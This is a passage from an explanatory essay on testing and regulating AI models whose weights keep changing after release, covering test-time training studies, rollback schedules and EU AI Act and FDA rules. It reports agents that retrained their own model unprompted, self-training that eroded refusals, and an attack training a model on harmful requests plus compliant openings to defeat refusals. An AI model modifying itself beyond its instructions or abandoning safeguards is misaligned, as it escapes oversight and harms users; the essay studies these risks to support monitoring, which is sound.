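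Antonelli, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Test-Time Training Undermines Safety Guardrails*, looked at resetting updates directly. They took 50 harmful requests, trained a chat model on the text of one request for a few steps, sampled ten answers, and restored the weights before the next. The training text contained no answer and no attempt to trick the model. These are the percentages of requests that got at least one harmful answer:

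| Gradient steps | None | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 8 | 18 | 10 | 8 | 4 |
| Gemma 7B | 10 | 18 | 6 | 8 | 6 |
| Llama3 8B | 2 | 0 | 24 | 20 | 22 |
| Qwen3 8B | 0 | 16 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| Qwen3 32B | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| Llama3 70B | 4 | 4 | 6 | 4 | 8 |

The first three models updated all their weights, and the others used LoRA adapters. Antonelli and colleagues report that, with LoRA, the average across all seven models rose from 4% to 17%. They conclude that test-time training is enough to erode safety without an attacker.

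The table supports a weaker claim, that harmless updates can weaken refusals but did so reliably in only some of the smaller models tested. Only Llama3 8B stays clearly above its starting point. The increases for Gemma and the smallest Qwen model were four or five requests out of 50, and they mostly vanished after a second step. The two largest models barely changed. Qwen3 8B and the 120-billion-parameter GPT-OSS also barely changed when Antonelli and colleagues ran the updates through Tinker, a commercial fine-tuning service.

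When attackers trained the model on five other harmful requests, each followed by the opening words of a compliant answer, the average rose to 95% with LoRA. After ten steps, GPT-OSS gave a harmful answer to every request. Restoring the weights afterwards protected the next user, but the model had already answered the attacker.

This matters for models that train on whatever they read, because anyone who writes part of the text, including the supplier in the negotiation, also writes part of the training data. It is an open question whether a few malicious lines would have the same effect in a long document, where thousands of other tokens also contribute to the updates.

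None of these models was trained with an outer loop. Antonelli and colleagues fine-tuned ordinary chat models, whose developers had trained them to refuse harmful requests with weights that stay fixed during use. An outer loop could instead train a model to refuse after its weights are updated. There seems to be no published safety test of TTT-E2E or any other model trained with an outer loop, so it is unclear how well this would work.

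Khattar, Rashid and colleagues (2026), in *Amplification Effects in Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, studied updates that build up over many inputs. They trained five small models for 250 steps on maths questions. Each model answered each question 64 times, and they treated its most common answer as correct and trained it to give that answer more often. They then tested the models on three sets of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past refusals. In 14 of the 15 comparisons, the share of harmful answers changed by six percentage points or less. In the other, it fell from 35% to 5%.

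Adding 50 harmless instruction-following prompts to the maths questions raised the share of harmful answers in all three models with reported results, presumably because training rewarded the models for complying. Adding jailbreaks mostly made models refuse more, but in Qwen2.5-1.5B the share of harmful answers to one set of prompts rose from an already high 82% to 94%.

The voting explains why the effect can go either way. If a model refuses a request in 60% of its samples, refusals will win a vote among 64 samples about 93% of the time, and training will then raise the refusal rate. If it refuses in 40%, training can push the rate towards zero. Refusals do have an advantage, because they tend to end in the same words, while harmful answers vary and split the vote. A modest difference at release could therefore become a large one after a few hundred updates.

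Safety can also decline gradually with longer self-training. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) followed two 7-billion-parameter models that set themselves coding tasks and trained on their attempts. The share of safe answers to harmful requests, measured every ten steps, trended downward over 200 steps. At least one of the models was a base model without dedicated safety training, so the decline may look different in a finished chatbot. They also tested an agent that operates a computer. It refused harmful instructions at first but carried them out after self-training.

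A developer may not have planned the update. Irregular's *Agentic Self-Modification in Open-Weights Systems*, published in September 2026, describes agents that retrained the model they ran on without anyone telling them to.

### Capability and disposition

An update can weaken a model's refusals without adding to its knowledge. Two gradient steps on a one-line request made Llama3 8B more likely to reveal whatever its weights already held about making a bomb, but didn't teach it how to make one. If the developer had measured that knowledge with the refusals removed, the measurement would still be accurate after the update.

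Capability results can instead expire because the model learns a skill it lacked when tested. A test run before the Hope model received material on two rare languages would have correctly found that it couldn't translate them, but that finding would soon have been out of date. A release test's finding that a model lacks a dangerous skill could expire in the same way if users can teach it that skill.

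Continued learning doesn't always make a model more capable. *ContinualDrive* (2026) compares updated driving planners, which choose a car's path, with the versions originally released. In its main set of 24 training runs, no updated planner measurably outperformed the original in simulated driving. One planner showed no detectable change in two runs of the same updating method and got worse in a third. The outcome can therefore depend on chance in training as well as on the method.

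What a model can do and how it tends to behave can also change together, which makes a single test misleading. When Khattar and colleagues mixed one set of jailbreaks into the maths questions, Llama-3.2-1B's share of harmful answers fell from 6% to 1%, so a safety test alone would have shown an improvement. But the model solved only 1.2% of the maths problems afterwards, compared with 10.8% when it trained on maths alone, and it often answered 0 whatever the problem.

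Even the scoring can go wrong after an update. Antonelli and colleagues collected 50 outputs in which an updated model had broken down into gibberish or repetition, often after an opening such as "Sure, here is". The standard AI judge rated all 50 as harmful, so the researchers counted an answer as harmful only if it also made sense.

### Is a frozen model any different?

Updates may be small and confined to a few layers, which is one reason to worry less. If the weights do sit in a safe basin, a short update should usually leave them there, and if the weights are reset, each update starts again from the middle of the basin. The results for the larger models are consistent with this.

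Persistent updates can add up, however. If a model refuses a certain request 99% of the time (4.6 in log-odds) and each session lowers its log-odds of refusing by 0.01, it still refuses 98.99% of the time after one session. To detect that change reliably, testers would need about 16 million trials before the session and another 16 million after it. After 300 such sessions, the model refuses only 83% of the time. If the changes went in random directions, they would mostly cancel out, with a typical total shift of about 0.17 in log-odds, and the model would still refuse about 99% of the time. The total change therefore depends on whether the updates consistently push the same way. They seem to have done so in Shao and colleagues' self-training experiment, but nobody has published such a measurement for everyday conversations.

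A stronger objection is that frozen models also change their behaviour after release. Schreiber and Goldstein cite work by Afonin and colleagues in which examples in the context, with no change to the weights, led to misaligned answers 2% to 17% of the time on medical and security topics. Shao and colleagues had a coding agent built on Qwen3-Coder-480B write notes on strategy while it worked through ordinary software problems. Its refusal rate for harmful code requests fell from 99.4% before it had any notes to 54.4% with the notes in its context, although its weights stayed the same. This is a bigger change than harmless test-time training caused in any model in the table above.

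The world around a frozen model also changes. *Position* (2026) argues that deployed agents encounter sequences of events that no finite training period contained, and that regulations and priorities shift after release. A frozen model can therefore become unsuited to its job. The paper gives this as a reason for agents to keep learning wherever they can still get feedback on their performance.

The argument about history applies to any system that carries information from one session to the next. The behavior of an agent with frozen weights and a growing file of notes also depends on everything that has happened since release, and testing the agent without its notes doesn't show how it behaves with them. The developer can get the tested model back by clearing the notes or, if the model updates its weights, by restoring $W_0$. Notes are easier to correct one at a time than weight updates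 are.

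## How can a model that keeps learning be tested, and what do the rules require?

Pre-release tests cover only the released weights, so a developer whose model keeps learning also has to test it after release. That requires limiting what updates can change, testing copies that have already learned, saving snapshots, rerunning a fixed set of tests, deciding in advance when to roll back, and logging the data used for each update. Researchers have tried several of these steps separately, mostly to study forgetting or misalignment.

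### Limiting what can change

The simplest limit is to freeze most of the weights. For example, TTT-E2E updates only some of the MLPs in the last quarter of the network, which leaves less to save and compare. But changing a small set of weights can still do a lot of damage. Antonelli and colleagues' attack worked on nearly every harmful request when it trained only LoRA adapters.

The developer can also cap how far the weights may move from their released values:

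$$\lVert W_n - W_0 \rVert \le R.$$

If an update would cross the limit, the software scales it down. This stops runaway changes and controls random drift, but it doesn't control the direction of the change. Suppose the model refuses a certain request 99% of the time, which is a score of 4.6 in log-odds. The score depends on 10,000 weights, and the activations that multiply those weights form a vector of length 5. If the limit allows a total weight change of length 1, a change of that length in a random direction typically shifts the score by only about 5/√10,000, or 0.05, which hardly matters. A change of the same length directly against the activations lowers the score by 5, and the model then refuses only 40% of the time.

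A limit on behaviour, like STABLE's check for forgetting, is more direct. Such a check should compare the updated model with the released version as well as with the version before the update, because small losses can add up even when every update passes.

### Testing copies that have already learned

Before release, the developer can run the update rule on many invented histories and test the resulting copies. For the contract assistant, a realistic history might be six months of negotiations with one supplier. A hostile one might include a supplier who hides instructions in attachments, or a user who keeps asking for other customers' prices. The histories should also include harmless material, because such material made some of Khattar and colleagues' models less safe.

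Testers should check each copy's refusals and commitments, and whether it has picked up dangerous skills that the released model lacked. They should also run the same histories with weight updates switched off. Otherwise they can't tell whether the weights changed the behaviour or text in the context did, as happened with Shao and colleagues' note-taking agent.

The relevant sample size is the number of histories tested. If 300 histories produce no bad copy, the developer can be 95% confident that fewer than about 1% of similar histories would. With 10,000 users, that allows up to about 100 bad copies. Asking one copy another thousand questions doesn't improve this bound.

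Histories also have to be long enough to reveal misalignment that can appear late in training, as it did in Schreiber and Goldstein's experiments. This step can't cover histories that nobody thought of.

### Saving snapshots and repeating the tests

A snapshot is a saved copy of the weights at a particular time. It lets the developer go back to an earlier model and find out roughly when a problem started. To reproduce the model's behaviour, the developer also needs the optimizer's momentum, any saved notes or attention cache, and the software version.

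Snapshots take little space if all users share the weights. For the largest TTT-E2E model, twelve weekly snapshots of the fast weights take up about 15 GB. If 10,000 users each have their own copy of the weights, the snapshots take up 155 TB. Snapshots also miss anything that happens between them, such as a model that starts leaking prices on Tuesday and stops by Friday.

The developer then runs the same tests on every snapshot, restoring the saved weights after each trial so that the model doesn't learn from the test. The three kinds of retention need separate scores, and so do refusals and dangerous capabilities, because an average can hide a collapse in one of them. Shao and colleagues found a gradual decline by taking repeated measurements during self-training.

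A fixed set of test questions makes results comparable over time but can reveal only the problems it covers. The model may also learn the answers if the questions leak into the text it trains on, so the developer should keep the set private and replace part of it regularly. Antonelli and colleagues found that scoring can go wrong after an update, so testers also need to check the scoring.

### A schedule for catching a rise from 1% to 2%

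Suppose all users share one model, which breaks some rule in 1% of the situations where the rule applies. The developer wants to know if that rises to 2%. One workable plan is to save a snapshot every week for 12 weeks, run 2,000 trials on each, and raise an alarm at 34 or more failures. If $X$ is the number of failures at one snapshot,

$$\Pr(X \ge 34 \mid 1\%) \approx 0.0026, \qquad \Pr(X \ge 34 \mid 2\%) \approx 0.85.$$

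The threshold has to be well above the expected 20 failures because the developer checks twelve times. If nothing changes, the chance of at least one false alarm over the whole period is about 3%.

| True failure rate | Expected failures in 2,000 trials | Alarm at one snapshot | Alarm within two snapshots |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 20 | 0.3% | 0.5% |
| 1.5% | 30 | 25% | 44% |
| 2% | 40 | 85% | 98% |

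Testing one snapshot after the rise will therefore probably detect it, and testing two almost certainly will. With only 1,000 trials per snapshot and a similar rate of false alarms, the chance of detecting it on the first test after the rise drops to about 53%. If the rise happens at a random time, weekly testing detects it after about five days on average, and monthly testing after about three weeks.

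A gradual rise is harder to catch, but the developer can combine results from several snapshots. If the last four averaged a failure rate of 1.5%, they would produce about 120 failures in 8,000 trials instead of the expected 80, a difference that would almost never occur by chance.

These figures rest on several assumptions:

- The developer knows that the starting rate is 1%. Measuring it with 20,000 trials before release leaves a 95% margin of about 0.14 points either way. If the true rate was 1.14% all along, the chance of a false alarm over 12 weeks rises from 3% to about 18%.
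- The trials are independent. If they came from 100 user copies with 20 trials each, and results within a copy had a correlation of 0.05, the developer would need about 3,900 trials for the same precision.
- The test situations resemble real use, and the scoring is equally accurate before and after the updates. A judge that starts to misclassify 1% of good answers would make an unchanged model appear to fail 2% of the time.

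The 12 weeks of tests take 24,000 trials, and the baseline takes another 20,000. This is practical if each trial is a short request to a saved model. If each trial required reading a new negotiation of 100,000 tokens, the weekly tests alone would take 2.4 billion tokens.

A developer that keeps a separate copy of the model for each user needs a different test plan. In the earlier example, 10 of 10,000 copies have drifted and fail half of all dangerous requests. If the other copies fail 1% of them, the developer could give ten such requests to each of 2,600 random copies and look more closely at any copy that fails at least twice. This has about a 95% chance of finding at least one drifted copy, and it also flags about 11 copies that haven't drifted. The developer would have to test every copy to find all ten.

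### Rolling back and tracing the cause

A developer who chooses the rollback rules after seeing bad results will be tempted to explain those results away. Under the schedule above, an alarm could stop all updates immediately and start 2,000 new trials on the same snapshot. If at least 30 of those trials fail, the developer restores the last good snapshot. This rule would roll back a model with a true failure rate of 2% about 96% of the time, and would roll back an unchanged model only about 2% of the time. Some events, such as the model revealing one customer's price ceiling to another, should trigger a rollback without further trials.

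Rolling back the weights undoes both useful and harmful learning. It doesn't recall emails the model has sent or clear notes stored outside the weights. The problem will also return if the text that caused it is still waiting to be processed.

A log of the data behind each update helps developers find the text that caused a failure. Suppose a shared model makes 7,000 updates in a week and one of them caused the failure. The developer can restore the last good snapshot, replay half of the updates, and test the result. Repeatedly halving the range that contains the problem isolates the update in about 13 rounds. This method fails when the cause is spread over thousands of updates that each have little effect.

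Replaying updates requires the original text, as does removing a rule from the fast weights. If the developer deletes a customer's data on request, it can no longer replay the updates exactly.

### The EU AI Act on systems that keep learning

The European Union's AI Act has specific rules for systems that keep learning, but only for those it classes as high-risk. High-risk systems include AI in certain regulated products, such as medical devices, and AI for sensitive purposes such as hiring, education and law enforcement. The contract assistant probably wouldn't count as high-risk, but a similar model that ranked job applicants would.

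Providers must put a high-risk system through a conformity assessment, which checks it against the Act's requirements, and repeat the assessment after a "substantial modification". If every weight update counted as one, a learning system would need a new assessment after every session. Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the initial assessment and described in the technical documentation. Recital 128, part of the Act's explanatory preamble, adds that the assessment must also have covered those changes.

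Nobody can determine the exact weights in advance, because they depend on what users will write. The most plausible reading of Article 43(4) is that the provider has to specify the update method and the range within which performance may move. Schnurr (2026), in *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, similarly argues that changes from online learning can be exempt if the provider anticipated and assessed them and they stay within the limits set in the risk assessment. Schnurr wrote the paper for the think tank CERRE, with support or input from members including Apple and Microsoft. The limits and adapted copies described above would be a natural way to provide evidence that changes stay within bounds, although the article doesn't prescribe any particular test.

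Providers therefore have a reason to define the initial range broadly, which Schnurr describes as a strategic choice. A broad range means fewer new assessments, but it should require more evidence at the start. The EU's AI Office was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification in June 2026.

The range also has to make sense for different groups of people. Schnurr gives the example of a hiring system whose accuracy shifts slightly between demographic groups after it retrains on the past year's applications. The sampling schedule above could easily miss such a shift. If its 2,000 trials cover ten groups equally, a rise in one group's failure rate from 1% to 2% means about four failures instead of two. To test each group as carefully as the whole, the developer would need 2,000 trials per group.

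Even an approved change to one system can cause problems in a system that depends on it. In another of Schnurr's examples, a hospital uses one system to estimate the risk of surgery and a second to monitor patients afterwards. The second sets its alarms partly according to the first one's risk scores. A planned update can make the first system more accurate but give the second scores unlike those it was tested on. Neither system has necessarily undergone a substantial modification, so the snapshots of one model can all pass their tests while the two systems perform worse together.

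Article 15(4) requires developers of high-risk systems that keep learning to eliminate or reduce, as far as possible, the risk that biased outputs influence later inputs, which is known as a feedback loop. A hiring system creates such a loop if it learns from the careers of people who were hired because it ranked them highly, since it gets no data on how the people it rejected would have done. The provider must also monitor the system after release, which Recital 155 describes as key to dealing promptly with risks from systems that continue to learn.

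These duties aren't fully in force yet. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) left Articles 15(4) and 43(4) unchanged but postponed the main requirements for high-risk systems until 2 December 2027 for the listed sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 43 isn't in the postponed part of the Act, so it has formally applied since August 2026, but it will have little practical effect until the requirements that systems are assessed against also apply.

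Systems on the market before those dates are exempt unless their design later changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 regardless. According to the regulation's preamble, the exemption lasts only while the design stays the same, but neither the preamble's explanation nor the amended article mentions learned weights. A company could therefore release a hiring system in November 2027 that keeps learning, and argue that its design had not changed even if its behaviour had changed a lot.

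The EU AI Act's wording on learning systems doesn't distinguish between weight updates that are reset and those that persist. Article 43(4) covers systems that "continue to learn" after release, which Recital 128 describes as automatically adapting how they carry out their functions. Taken literally, that could include a model that changes its weights while reading a document and then restores them. But the case for reassessing such a model is much weaker than for one that keeps its updates, because its behaviour doesn't depend on earlier sessions.

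### General-purpose models

The AI Act has separate rules for general-purpose models, which include the large language models behind chatbots. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of obligations for providers of general-purpose AI models* (2025) treat everything the original provider does to a model after the start of its main pretraining run, before or after release, as part of the same model's lifecycle. The provider could therefore update the model behind a chatbot every day for years, using its users' conversations, and it would legally remain the same model.

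That doesn't excuse the developer from retesting. The Act requires providers of models with "systemic risk" to assess and reduce those risks continuously throughout the model's lifecycle. It presumes systemic risk in models trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The European Commission suggests combining ongoing measures with more thorough ones at regular intervals and before key decisions. Its passage on lifecycles doesn't address weights that change during use. The passage also sets no interval or number of tests, so a provider could use the weekly schedule above but the passage doesn't require it.

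A company that modifies another company's model becomes a provider with its own obligations only if the modification uses more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. The law firm Orrick notes in *EU Commission* (2025) that this threshold never applies to the original provider, and that the modifier's obligations cover only the modification. If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the threshold is instead a third of 10²⁵ operations for models with systemic risk and a third of 10²³ for other general-purpose models, according to another law firm, Freshfields.

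Continued learning would rarely reach that threshold. If learning from a token during use took as much compute as it does in training, a customer of the largest TTT-E2E model would have to process about 55 billion tokens to reach a third of the original training compute. That is roughly 550,000 negotiations of 100,000 tokens each.

Compute is also a poor guide to how much behaviour has changed, since Qi and colleagues needed only ten examples to remove most of a model's refusals. The threshold may sensibly spare small companies paperwork, but it wouldn't identify the updates that most need testing.

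It's also less clear who has modified a model when ordinary use changes its weights. If the original developer runs the updates on its own servers, they probably count as its own development, even though customers write the text the model learns from. A company that downloads a model and lets it learn from the company's documents is more likely to count as the modifier.

### Approving changes in advance

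The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can already approve some changes to AI-enabled medical devices before they happen. A manufacturer applying to sell a device can include a predetermined change control plan, which the FDA reviews along with the device. If the FDA approves both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new application. Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans* (2024) notes that these plans may be particularly useful for devices designed to evolve over time.

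According to the FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), a predetermined change control plan describes the changes a manufacturer intends to make, the methods it will use to develop, validate and implement them, and their expected impact. These plans cover modifications based on the software's continued learning, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI-Enabled Device Software Functions*. RAPS (2024), an association for regulatory professionals, reported that the final guidance added a section on version control.

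The three parts fit the test procedure quite well. For a learning model that reads heart scans, the first part could state which weights may change, how often, and within what accuracy limits. The second could set out the fixed test set, the 2,000 trials per snapshot and the alarm at 34 failures. The third could report how copies that had adapted to different hospitals behaved before release, including one at a hospital with an unusual scanner or badly labelled images.

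This approach is hard to extend to a general-purpose assistant mainly because the assistant does so many different things. A heart-scan model has one task, and doctors can often find out the right answer later. The contract assistant might also write code and give medical advice, and every session could change how it does each of these tasks. Its developer would have to choose a limited set of behaviours for the plan to protect, such as keeping customers' prices confidential, but a test of confidentiality wouldn't show that the model had started giving worse medical advice.
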